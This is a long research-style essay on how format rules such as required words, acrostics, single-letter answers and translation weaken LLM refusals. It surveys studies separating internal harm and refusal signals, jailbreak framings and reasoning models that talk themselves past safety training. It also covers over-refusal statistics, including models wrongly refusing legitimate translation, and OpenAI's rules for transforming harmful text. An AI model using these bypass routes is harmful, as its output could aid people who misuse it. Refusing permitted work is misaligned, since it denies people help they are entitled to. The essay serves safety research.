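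None of these completion studies also asked the model for the same content in a plain request, so a toxic continuation might come from the opening's subject, from the model's tendency to match tone, or, most important here, from a weaker tendency to refuse when continuing text. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that supplying the opening of a model's answer can raise harmful compliance. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* for tasks with automatic validators, but they built those tasks to produce it and did not measure how common it is in ordinary use.

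### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A better experiment would use harmful topics for half the requests and harmless topics for the other half. The model would answer each request with no writing rule, with a rule requiring certain words, and with an irrelevant rule, such as using exactly two paragraphs. The irrelevant rule would show the effect of adding any extra instruction. The required words should be ordinary and the same for both kinds of topic, so that the list itself adds no harm.

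The following figures are invented. Each row represents 400 prompts, and the percentages are shares of all 400.

| Topic | Writing task | Refused | Rule met | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Free | 93% | – | 4% |
| Harmful | Two paragraphs | 91% | 8% | 5% |
| Harmful | Required words | 84% | 14% | 10% |
| Harmless | Free | 2% | – | 0% |
| Harmless | Two paragraphs | 2% | 96% | 0% |
| Harmless | Required words | 3% | 88% | 0% |

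Requiring words raises the harmful response rate from 4% to 10%, a difference of 6 percentage points. If the two groups of prompts are independent, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, is:

- √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 400 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points.

The 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 to 9.5 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The two-paragraph rule raises the rate by only 1 point, which suggests that most of the increase comes from restricting the words. The harmless rows show that the model can usually follow the rule and that the rule doesn't make it more willing to answer in general.

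Using the same 400 topics for each task would make the comparison more precise. If all 16 topics that led to harm in free writing also did so with required words, along with 24 others, the standard error would fall to about 1.2 points. The experiment would still miss small effects. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, asking for a list raised harmful compliance by 1.5 points on average. The experiment would need about 3,150 independent prompts per row to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

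The harm score should reflect how serious and useful the harmful content is, because a formal rule might make a model comply more often but give less help each time. The comparison should also include answers that break the rule. A refusal in plain prose usually breaks it, so excluding those answers would remove most refusals from one side of the comparison.

The harmful-sounding words need their own test, and *Which Words a Model Fears* has a good design for one. It paired 24 such words with neutral ones of similar length, for example "illegal" with "compass", and added each word to the same 96 prompts. Swapping words this way in a required-words task would separate the effect of harmful-sounding words from the effect of having to use a list.

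For acrostics, the judge should score the sentences and the initials separately, then together. The experiment would need acrostics on harmful topics that spell a harmless name, and acrostics on harmless topics that spell a harmful word. For completions, the plain request should ask for a sentence on the same subject as the supplied opening. The opening should be harmless, since otherwise the user would have written some of the harmful content the judge is scoring.

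## Does the model miss the harm, or notice it and carry on?

Epifantsev and colleagues found that telling a model to reply with a single letter removed most of its refusals. The model may not have noticed that the questions were dangerous, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. These two failures probably need different remedies, but counting refusals doesn't show which one occurred.

Open-weight models offer another kind of evidence because researchers can record their internal activity as they read and write. Several studies since 2025 have searched that activity for a sign of harm distinct from refusal. None used acrostics or lists of required words, though one included translation and text continuation.

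### Four explanations

Take the cinema chatbot again, which must never reveal how a film ends. A user asks for an acrostic about a detective film, and the last line of the poem names the murderer. This could have happened in at least four ways:

- The model never registered that the line gives away the ending.
- The model registered it, but this did not lead to a refusal.
- The model registered it only once it had begun to write, and then carried on.
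- The model treated the task as permissible, perhaps because its training had made poems an exception.

If we could measure one signal for harm and another for refusal, each explanation would predict a pattern.

| Explanation | Harm signal before writing | Refusal signal before writing | Harm signal during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm never registered | Low | Low | Low |
| Harm registered without refusal | High | Low | High |
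| Harm registered late | Low | Low | High |
| Task treated as permissible | High, unless reasoning lowers it | Low | High, unless reasoning lowers it |

The signals alone barely distinguish a model in which noticing harm fails to trigger refusal from one that judges the task acceptable. The model's behaviour can help tell them apart. If it judges the task acceptable, its decision should change when the facts about permission change, for example if the user says that everyone reading the poem has seen the film. If noticing harm fails to trigger refusal, the decision should change with the form of the request even when those facts stay the same.

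### Measuring a signal

A model passes text, split into tokens, through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has an activation, a list of numbers that later layers work from. Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token. A direction is a line through the space of possible activations, and the usual way to find one is to compare two sets of prompts:

- direction = (average activation on set A − average activation on set B) ÷ the length of that difference.
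- projection = each number in an activation × the matching number in the direction, added up.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two requests for a film's ending give (3, 5) and (7, 3), which average (5, 4). Two requests for showing times give (1, −1) and (3, 1), which average (2, 0). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

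A new request asks who the murderer is. Its activation is (4, 3), which projects to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The average projection is 6.2 for the requests for endings and 1.2 for the other set, so the new request is closer to the requests for endings.

Suppose we repeat the method at a slightly later token, using requests the chatbot declined and requests it answered, and get the direction (0.8, −0.6). Declined requests project to about 5 and answered ones to about 1. If the murderer request has an activation of (2, 1) at this token, its projection is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, which matches the answered requests, so the chatbot has registered a request for the ending and is about to answer it.

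Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For these two it is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

A direction captures every consistent difference between the two sets of prompts. If all the requests for endings were questions and all the others were commands, the direction would partly measure grammar. A high projection also doesn't show that the model uses the information, only that the information is present. To test whether it does, researchers push the model's activations along the direction as it runs (called steering) and see whether its behaviour changes.

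### Evidence that harm and refusal are separate

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. The second comes slightly later because chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's message.

They sorted plain requests into four groups, by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster of activations, and harmless requests that it accepted formed another. The model's mistakes were the informative cases. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt this reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model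 was about to refuse or accept them.

In these mistakes, the model tended to detect harm correctly but act on something else. The harm signal also appears before the first word of the answer, which weakens the idea that fitting words to a form leaves a model too little capacity to detect harm, at least when the harm is plain in the request. But a rule about form is also part of the prompt, so it could still change how the model processes the rest.

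Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. Two unrelated concepts would produce a low cosine, but so would two badly measured directions, so their steering test is more convincing. Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals cannot distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the normal answer is "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change it to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

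In the discussion of a blog post also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question differs from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that steering along it may just produce words that express refusal. If so, a rule about form might suppress refusal by ruling out words such as "Sorry". This is speculation, but it would fit the result for single letters.

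The same post reports that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. A low reading on a general harmfulness direction is therefore weak evidence that the model missed the harm, because the direction may not suit that category of risk.

Training may explain why the two signals are separate. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed OLMo-3-7B through its published training snapshots. Near the end of pre-training, the directions that distinguish moral from neutral text were almost identical to their final pre-training form (cosine 0.999). Later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, after which they stayed in place. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the pre-trained model (cosine 0.155 with the final version). This suggests that the model learns much of what it represents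 about right and wrong from ordinary text, and learns to refuse afterwards.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested what refusal depends on by copying parts of the activations between requests in 42 matched pairs. In OLMo-3, refusal depended on a narrow harm signal and little on the wider moral information the model used when asked to judge right and wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal seemed to depend on broader moral content, so the link between moral judgment and refusal probably differs between model families.

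*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar separation between detecting harm and refusing across languages, which is relevant to translation and to answers in a required language. A simple classifier could identify the language of a text 99.6% of the time from a multilingual model's first layer, but only 40% of the time from layer 11, where guessing would give 17%. Harm became readable in the same middle layers, and the English harm direction had a cosine of about 0.90 with those for Indian languages. The change in activations that accompanied refusal came later and lay nearly at right angles to the harm direction. Such a model could detect harm about equally well in two languages and still refuse more reliably in one of them. The harm signal was measurably stronger in English, however, so detection also differs somewhat between languages.

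### Before the answer and during it

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals on prompts designed to get round refusals, both before and after the model started its answer. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and found the directions for prompts by comparing 300 harmful prompts with 300 harmless ones. For answers, they averaged activations over the first 32 tokens and calculated new directions. They subtracted the activations for harmless answers from those for harmful answers to get the harm direction, and the activations for harmful answers from those for refusals to get the refusal direction.

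The prompts put a harmful request in a misleading frame, reworded it, or disguised it in a technical form. The table describes cases where this worked on Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary requests for comparison.

| Prompts | Harm signal before writing | Refusal signal before writing | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Low | Low | Low |
| Harmful, plainly worded | High | High | High |
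| Harmful, in a misleading frame | High | Low | High |
| Harmful, reworded | Below zero | High | High |
| Harmful, disguised | Near zero | Near zero | Moderate |

No single explanation covers all of these. The misleading frame produced the pattern expected when harm is registered but the request isn't refused. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports a similar weakening between the request and the start of the answer in three model families, using harmful and harmless requests matched for topic and form. The reworded and disguised prompts look more like cases where harm is registered late, since the harm signal appeared only during the answer.

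The reworded prompts are awkward for any simple account of refusal. Their refusal signal was high before writing began, yet the model answered. Chua and colleagues summarise their results by saying that successful prompts suppress the refusal direction, which does not fit this case. Either the signal has to reach some level that these prompts did not reach, or the direction measures something looser than a decision to refuse. (The paper also gives two accounts of reworded prompts in Qwen, describing their harm signal as moderate to high in one passage and negative in another.)

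The most striking result is that the harm signal returned. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it, but too late to change its response. When prompts were reworded or given a misleading frame, the refusal signal also returned, but the model still carried on.

"Recognises" may be too strong a word, though. The researchers built the harm direction for answers by subtracting harmless answers from harmful ones, so it would capture whatever usually distinguishes the two, including subject and vocabulary. Nearly any text about a dangerous subject might score highly on it. A stricter test would compare harmful answers with harmless ones on the same subjects, such as safety advice, and then steer along the direction during the answer to see whether the model stops. The published plot shows each group at the token where its signal peaked, which makes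 all the signals look stronger, although harmless answers still scored low.

To see whether the arrangement of directions was general, Chua and colleagues repeated the geometric part of the analysis on Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. In all five model families, the directions for harm and refusal were distinct during the answer, and each resembled the matching direction from the prompt. How far the two separated before writing varied. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the layer to examine in each model with a score that rewards exactly these properties:

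- layer score = separation before writing × separation during the answer × match between the harm directions × match between the refusal directions.

The results could be quite different at other layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harm and refusal nearly coincided around layer 12 and diverged only in the late layers. The three extra families were also used only in the comparison of directions, so the evidence that the harm signal returns during an answer comes from Llama and Qwen.

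HARC did not test word lists, acrostics or translation. A request for an acrostic on a harmful topic states the topic openly, so before the model starts writing, the request should probably resemble HARC's misleadingly framed prompts more than its disguised ones. The harm is also explicit in a request to translate a harmful passage. If these guesses are right, models that fail in constrained writing would usually recognize the harm but not refuse, and training could use that recognition. Chua and colleagues use their findings this way, training models to link the harm signal to the refusal signal.

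### Treating the task as acceptable

A model might register harm and still proceed because it treats the request as legitimate. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) offers some evidence, based only on behaviour. It counts cases in which a model scored at least 4 out of 5 for identifying a harm but also gave guidance that scored at least 3 out of 5 for harmfulness. This happened in 4% of cases about trafficking, 39% about labour, 53% about science fraud and 79% about surveillance.

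If the link between harm and refusal were just weak, we might expect it to fail at similar rates across subjects. The spread suggests that models treat some harmful subjects as acceptable to help with and others as off limits. This is partly reasonable, since employers and shops run lawful surveillance systems, while trafficking is never lawful. But models complied with 73.3% of requests about the surveillance of dissent, compared with 93.3% about workplace surveillance, so lawful uses are unlikely to explain all of the compliance.

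The models also identified the harm under one framing of the subject and gave the guidance under another. A model that labels something harmful when prompted to assess it may not register the harm while designing a system. Chu and colleagues found that asking for a safety check first reduces harmful output, but this doesn't settle the question either. The check could make the model register the harm, or make a signal that was already present affect the output.

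Reasoning models can change their assessment of a request before they answer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models trained on harmless reasoning problems sometimes reasoned their way around their safety training without an adversarial prompt, and that this reasoning could lower the perceived harmfulness of a request. Reblitz-Richardson likewise found that reasoning could lead OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b toward or away from refusing.

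A reasoning model's harm signal can change while it reasons, which complicates any measurement of it. Suppose a model is asked to translate an unpleasant letter, registers it as harmful, and then writes in its scratchpad that the user is probably a student of the language. If the harm signal then falls, a researcher who measured it only at the start of the translation would wrongly conclude that the model never registered the harm. Readings from before, during and after the reasoning would show the fall, but not whether the model had a good reason for it, since a guess about the user can lower the signal as easily as a fact can.

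### Tasks separate more sharply than refusals

Maskey and colleagues give more direct evidence about tasks, because they used sensitive or harmful text in ordinary tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to tell five tasks apart in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe was right 80% of the time at the first layer and 99% by layer 6.

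That is less surprising than it sounds, because every translation prompt began with much the same words. A probe could succeed at the first layer by spotting "Translate". The comparison between tasks and refusals is more useful. It relies on the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly a set of points divides into groups:

- silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b, where a is a point's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group.

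A silhouette score measures how well groups separate. A translation prompt that lies 3 units from the other translation prompts and 6 from the nearest other task scores (6 − 3) ÷ 6 = 0.5, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. In Llama, the average score for grouping prompts by task peaked at 0.45, at layer 12. Grouping the prompts within a task by whether the model refused them gave a peak of only 0.17, at a later layer. When the model wrongly refused a legitimate task, the prompt's activation shifted only slightly and stayed among those for the same task. Tasks also separated much more sharply than refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

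The scores do not show that the task keeps the harm from affecting the model's decision, because a large difference in activations can have no effect on a decision and a small one can determine it. The result does make harm harder to measure across tasks, since changing the task shifts every activation. Suppose that in plain prose, requests for a film's ending project to 6 on the cinema's direction and other requests project to 1, while in acrostics they project to 3 and −2. The gap between the two kinds of request is 5 in both formats, so the drop from 6 to 3 does not show a weaker signal. A study of constrained writing should therefore compare harmful and harmless topics under the same rule.

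The paper's appendix extends the experiment to twelve tasks, several of which are close to constrained writing. The table shows how often Llama refused a task that the researchers defined as legitimate.

| Task | Prompts | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | 49 | 36.7% |
| Identify keywords | 645 | 24.0% |
| Continue a passage | 186 | 5.9% |
| Shuffle the letters | 186 | 1.6% |
| Shuffle the words | 186 | 0.5% |

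The model refused least often on the tasks most purely about form. Shuffled letters are unreadable, so there is little to object to. Shuffled words keep every word of the original, yet the model refused only 1 prompt in 186. It may have treated shuffling as a puzzle exempt from the ordinary rules about content. Alternatively, its training may have included many harmless puzzles and no refusals of harmful ones, which would be another case of mismatched generalisation.

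The rates are not strictly comparable because the number of prompts differs so much between tasks. The continuation row also leaves out 56 refusals that the researchers counted as justified because a continuation can restate harmful content. A refusal rate also cannot show whether the model detected harm in the sentences it shuffled. Measuring the harm signal on the same sentence in a translation prompt and a shuffling prompt would be a fairly easy way to find out, as long as harmless sentences went through both tasks too.

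### Recognising verse

Harmful requests written as verse drew harmful answers surprisingly often in earlier tests. One possible reason is that models don't recognise the requests as verse. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, using Qwen3-14B with 1,197 harmful requests in prose and 1,200 in verse.

The researchers recorded the model's attention to different parts of the request while it wrote the first 50 tokens of its answer. To compare requests of different lengths, they averaged the attention within each combination of three stages of writing, four groups of layers and six kinds of token, such as punctuation and figurative language. This gave 72 numbers for each request. They then tested whether probes could predict two things from those numbers.

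| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the request is verse or prose | 98.5% | about 50% |
| Whether the answer to a prose request is safe | 67.3% | about 50% |
| Whether the answer to a verse request is safe | 65.8% | about 53% |

The attention pattern clearly reflects the form of the request. It is much less useful for predicting whether safety will fail, though the probes did somewhat better than guessing. More flexible classifiers did no better, so more complicated combinations of the 72 numbers do not seem to improve the prediction.

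The model's attention to punctuation was the strongest sign of prose, so the probe may be detecting differences in punctuation and line breaks between verse and prose, which a program could find without a language model. The model could also process verse differently without recognising it as verse. But the result counts against the idea that the model processes verse just like prose.

The attention result from Sorokoletova and colleagues does not show that the model missed the harm. Attention weights show where the model takes information from, but not what it does with that information afterwards. Zhao and colleagues and Chua and colleagues found their harm signals in activations, which this study did not examine. A model could have a strong harm signal for each of these poems even if its attention patterns predict safety poorly. Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also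 that they tested only one model, with its reasoning mode off.

The verse was in the request rather than the answer, so the finding applies to constrained writing mainly as a caution that a model can track a form very accurately and still give unsafe answers.

### Where the harm enters a constrained task

These studies mostly put the harm in the prompt, as transformation tasks do, so a model can register it before writing. The results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may well have registered harm in many of the passages it translated for Chu and colleagues, but nobody has published a measurement of this. A researcher would need to try putting the passage both first and last, because the last token of the instruction belongs to the passage if the passage comes last, and to the words "translate this into French" if the passage comes first.

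If the required words are ordinary, the prompt may contain nothing harmful. A low harm signal before writing would then be correct, even if the model went on to write something cruel, and any warning would have to appear during the answer. HARC provides evidence that a harm signal does appear during the answer, but only for harmful requests. In those cases the model can still attend to the prompt, so the signal may come from the request rather than from what the model is writing.

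Chua and colleagues averaged over the first 32 tokens. In an acrostic with eight tokens to a line, that would cover only about four lines, so it could miss an insult that takes fourteen lines to spell. A better place to look for that harm is the insult where it appears in the prompt.

Single-letter answers are probably the best place to start, because requiring them has a large, easily reproduced effect on refusal. Researchers could give Llama-3.1-8B the same dangerous and harmless multiple-choice questions, with and without the instruction to answer with a letter, and measure the harm and refusal signals at the end of the prompt. If the instruction narrows the gap in the harm signal between dangerous and harmless questions, it interferes with detecting harm. If that gap stays the same while the gap in the refusal signal shrinks, the model detects the harm and answers anyway. Varying the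 stated purpose of the questions would then help show whether the model treats the task as permissible.

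## When should a model carry out a formal task on harmful text?

Chu and colleagues think a model makes a mistake when it detects harm in a passage and translates the passage anyway, while Maskey and colleagues count a refusal to translate as the mistake.

Part of the conflict between the two papers comes from their texts. One of Maskey and colleagues' examples is a single question about making a poisonous gas, and someone reading a French translation would learn only that somebody had asked it. Some of Chu and colleagues' passages contain instructions, so a model could consistently translate the question but not the instructions. Maskey and colleagues, however, draw the line by task. They treat translation, sentiment analysis, code-breaking and answering questions about a supplied document as legitimate even when the text is an openly harmful instruction. They exclude rewriting because a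 request to make a call for violence more persuasive can be harmful in itself, but Chu and colleagues include polishing among their harmless tasks.

Each scoring method also ignores one kind of mistake. Chu and colleagues state that over-rejection does not occur in their work, because the passages are too severe to belong even in an educational context. A model that refused every request would therefore get a perfect score under their method, while one that translated everything would get a perfect score for over-refusal under the method of Maskey and colleagues.

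### One set of answers, three scores

A study of images shows how much the choice of label matters. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) turned 1,200 harmful instructions into pictures of text and asked 18 models to describe them. A judge model labelled each answer as a direct answer or a refusal. It separately decided whether the answer was a safe completion, defined here as one that described the harmless parts, such as the layout, and warned about the rest without passing on dangerous details.

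| Model | Direct answers | Refusals | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 85.5% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |

Chu and colleagues' approach would suggest counting a direct answer as a failure. By that measure, GPT-4.1 is the safest of the 18 models and GPT-5 ties for last. If a refusal counts as the failure instead, the order reverses. By Ren and colleagues' own standard, nearly every answer fails, and GPT-5-Nano ranks first with 12.9%.

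The refusal column is also misleading by itself. Ren and colleagues report that their human baseline both refused and gave a safe completion 100% of the time, so the judge seems to have labelled a partial description with a warning as a refusal. If all the models' safe completions were also labelled refusals, then 89% of GPT-5-Nano's refusals (12.9 ÷ 14.5) were safe completions, the answer the researchers wanted, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4.1's.

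Ren and colleagues' ideal answer is also open to dispute. A blind user who asks what a picture says would hear about its font and background instead of its words. They concede that repeating a harmful instruction is less risky than carrying it out, and they leave the trade-off to developers.

The standard tests of over-refusal don't settle when a model should carry out a formal task on harmful text. As Maskey and colleagues describe them, XSTest contrasts safe prompts with similar-looking unsafe ones, and OR-Bench supplies 80,000 machine-written prompts for large-scale testing. A safe prompt of this type might be "How do I kill the stage lights?" The contrast in XSTest is useful because a model that answers everything will fail on the unsafe prompts. But anyone who understands the question about stage lights will agree that it is safe, whereas people can fully understand a request to translate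 a genuine threat and still disagree about what the model should do. A model could therefore do well on these tests and still handle such texts badly, by either side's standard.

### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Rain is falling" uses the word "rain", while "'Rain' has four letters" mentions it. The distinction also applies to whole messages. Someone who pushes a note reading "Leave this street" through a neighbour's door uses the sentence to threaten. A police officer who copies the sentence into a report mentions it without threatening anyone.

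A moderator who translates threats so that a colleague can decide whether to remove them is mentioning the threats rather than making them. A historian whose summary begins "The pamphlet blames the millers for the famine" is also mentioning harmful text, as is a victim who asks what a message means or how to answer it. A model that refuses to help these people makes their work or situation harder and does not seem to protect anyone.

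Translating dangerous instructions to spread them in a new language is a different case, and putting them in quotation marks doesn't change that. Quoting a threat removes most of its force, because a threat depends on who sends it to whom. But instructions work for anyone who can follow them, and a bread recipe in quotation marks still makes bread. The distinction between quoting a text and using it therefore helps a lot with threats, insults and propaganda, but hardly at all with instructions.

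The distinction between reporting harmful text and producing it is easier to preserve in some tasks than in others. A summary can keep saying "the pamphlet claims", but a good translation of a threat is exactly the text that someone sending the threat would want. A request to polish a threat reveals more about the user's purpose than a request to translate one, because a moderator may need a translation but has no use for a better-written threat. The request is therefore some evidence that the user plans to send the threat, although they may be writing a novel.

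Chu and colleagues' labels already distinguish, to some extent, between mentioning a slur and using it. For example, the annotators and the automatic classifier both labelled as harmless an answer that described the slurs in a passage, partly censored them and advised against using them. The researchers also accept that models could over-reject milder material, such as a request to explain a discriminatory term not aimed at anyone.

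OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, sometimes requires a model to do more than mention harmful text. In one example, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. Two sample answers quote the same slogan and say where it came from. OpenAI approves only the one that also explains what is wrong with the slogan. But the model supplies the slogan in this example, and OpenAI has a separate rule for text that the user supplies.

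### What a human translator would do

Chu and colleagues argue for refusal mainly by comparing models with professional translators. They cite the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which they say requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, the law or the profession. They also mention a man named Mehanna, whom an American court convicted of providing material support to Al Qaeda, partly by translating extremist books and videos for a website.

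A duty to protect the public interest supports a narrower conclusion than Chu and colleagues' own. Courts, newspapers and historians need translations of vile texts, and the public usually benefits from them. A translator with this duty would have to consider what each translation is for, whereas Chu and colleagues count any harmful output as a failure regardless of its purpose. The Mehanna case also depended on more than the texts, since the crime was supporting an organisation.

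A translator can usually find out more than a model can, because translators often know the client and can ask what a document is for. Chu and colleagues also expect a conscientious person who comes across harmful material to stop and report it. OpenAI tells its models not to question users about their intent to decide whether to refuse, and not to act as law enforcers. A model that follows these rules must decide from the conversation alone. That limited evidence makes it hard to justify treating an ordinary user as a criminal, but it also gives the model little reason to think the request is safe when the text is very dangerous.

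The other argument for refusal is that a translation can reach new readers. This applies if the user plans to publish the translation, or if the user cannot read the original and so would get all of its information from the translation. In both cases, the usual reply that the user already has the text fails.

### OpenAI's rule

The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec mostly favours compliance. It divides disallowed content into three classes and treats user-supplied text separately.

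| Class | Examples | Can the model write it? | Can the model transform the user's copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never | Never |
| Restricted | Dangerous instructions, private personal data | No | Yes, within limits |
| Sensitive | Erotica, gore | In suitable contexts | Yes, within limits |

The permitted tasks include translating, summarising, paraphrasing, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar. The main limit is that the model should "only output material drawn from the user's own input". It may not fill in missing parts, refine dangerous details, or use a title or link to fetch text the user has not pasted. OpenAI's examples are mild: asking in German whether cannabis is legal, and turning a directory of former students into a spreadsheet with phone numbers.

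OpenAI gives two reasons for letting a model transform harmful text that the user supplies. The user already has the content, so "the incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal", and many simpler tools can translate or reformat text. OpenAI also points to legitimate uses such as content moderation. The argument about simpler tools is weakest for languages that ordinary software handles badly. In those languages, a capable model gives the most help to someone spreading harmful instructions, but refusing also does the most harm to people who need to read a message.

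In the Spec, OpenAI treats disallowed content in disguise, such as text written backwards or in cipher, as equivalent to the same content in plain form. This also applies to acrostics and other puzzles, so a model that may not write an insult may not spell it down the side of a poem either. The model may still change the form of much of the text that a user supplies.

OpenAI allows models to correct grammar but forbids them to clarify or correct instructions intended for illicit activities. This boundary is hard to follow in practice because an ordinary translation can clarify a dangerous instruction. For example, the harmless instruction "Add the milk to the flour when warm" doesn't specify which ingredient should be warm. A natural French version would probably have to, because milk is masculine in French, flour is feminine and the adjective has to agree with one of them.

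The rule dates back to at least February 2025. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's blog post about that month's version, lists transformations as allowed for restricted content and forbidden for prohibited content. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two updates since October 2025, on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. They list no change to the rule, although both updates included small edits that the notes do not itemise.

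The rule makes it more likely that OpenAI intended part of the rise in flagged answers between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of harm depend on one company's framework, but that company's rules for its models allow much of the translating and summarising that they count as failure.

The rule does not cover everything the study found. OpenAI forbids a model that extends a passage from adding disallowed material of its own. The permission also overrides only the rules on restricted and sensitive content, and OpenAI lists its ban on enabling self-harm under a separate heading. The rise in flagged answers about methods of self-harm therefore still looks like a fault. The Spec describes intended behaviour, so it cannot show whether OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 to translate these passages or the model did so for another reason.

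### Weighing a case

The decision seems to depend mostly on how severe the harm could be, what the answer adds to what the user could get anyway, who is likely to use it, and whether a harmless version would meet the request. A rough calculation can combine the first three:

- expected benefit of complying = (1 − q) × B
- expected harm of complying = q × a × S

Here q is the share of people sending such a request who would misuse the answer, and B is the benefit to each of the others. S is the harm if a misuse succeeds, and a is how much the answer raises the chance of success.

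Suppose 5% of the people who ask for a translation of a threatening message want to send it. Suppose also that each of the others gets a benefit of 1, that a successful threat does harm of 10, and that the translation raises the chance of success by only 0.1 because senders could easily use other software. The expected benefit is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.05, so the model should translate the message.

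Now suppose the text explains how to make a weapon that could kill thousands of people. One user in 1,000 would misuse it, the translation raises that user's chance of success by 0.01, and S is 1,000,000. The expected benefit is 0.999 and the expected harm is 0.001 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10, so the model should refuse even though almost everyone asking is innocent.

These numbers are invented, and no one appears to have measured q or a for real requests. But the calculation suggests a weakness in OpenAI's rule, which puts instructions for weapons of mass destruction in the same class as a list of private phone numbers. OpenAI refers to "limited requests" and says it may block or monitor some uses at the system level, which could cover the worst cases. Making severity an explicit limit on the permission to transform text would be safer.

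Suppose a user asks for two sentences containing "neighbour", "ladder" and "window". The words could be used in advice on burglary or in a description of a neighbour who borrows a ladder to clean a window. The harmless version meets the request completely, so the model has no reason to refuse or to write the burglary advice. The user's word list wouldn't justify that advice either, because the model would be supplying nearly all of the meaning.

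A slur on the list would be harder, because the model has to use it to follow the rule. It could mention the word in a sentence about a museum display on how the term became an insult. A program checking the list would accept that sentence, and OpenAI allows references to hateful language with suitable context. If the user also wants the sentences to tell a particular neighbour that someone is watching her window, the task itself is harmful, and the model should decline regardless of which words are on the list.

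Suppose a woman asks a model to translate a text message from a language she does not read. The message says "I know which bus you take." A softened translation would contain nothing harmful, but it would be dangerous for her because she might mistake a threat for small talk. The model should translate the message exactly and could add that it may be a threat.

Suppose a man asks the model to translate the same sentence into a former colleague's language. He might be offering to meet her at the stop. If he doesn't reveal his purpose, the model should probably translate it, because refusing would barely hinder a harasser and would deny help to everyone with an ordinary reason to ask. If he says he wants to frighten her, the model should refuse. OpenAI requires models to refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if they would have given the same answer in another context.

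If the message were instead a set of instructions for a mass-casualty weapon, the model could identify the kind of document and leave out the steps. That would be enough for a moderator to decide whether to remove the message. A historian preparing an exact edition would have to find a human translator, which seems acceptable when the possible harm is so large.

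## Which training data and rewards keep harm judgments active?

After deciding which translations and acrostics a model should decline, a developer still has to train the model to decline them. One possible explanation for the failures so far is that safety training included too few of these tasks.

### What the training data covers

Chu and colleagues found no translation tasks in a sample of 500 preference examples from hh-rlhf, which they call the largest public collection of its kind. A sample of that size can miss rare tasks. If one example in 200 involved translation, the sample would still have had an 8% chance of containing none (0.995^500 ≈ 0.08). Translation examples therefore probably make up less than about 0.6% of the collection, but even a share that small could be useful. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, 50 matching refusals protected models while making up only 0.5%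 of the training data.

Gaps in the data would matter less if refusal learned on some tasks spread reliably to others. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behaviour is inherently harder to extend to new tasks than the ability to do the tasks. Their theory covers a simple control problem, in which a program steers a system towards a goal. Each goal has a best controller if we ignore safety, and another if the controller must also withstand the worst possible disturbances. They compare how sharply the two controllers change when the goal changes:

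- Lipschitz constant = the largest value, over all pairs of tasks, of (difference between the controllers ÷ difference between the tasks).

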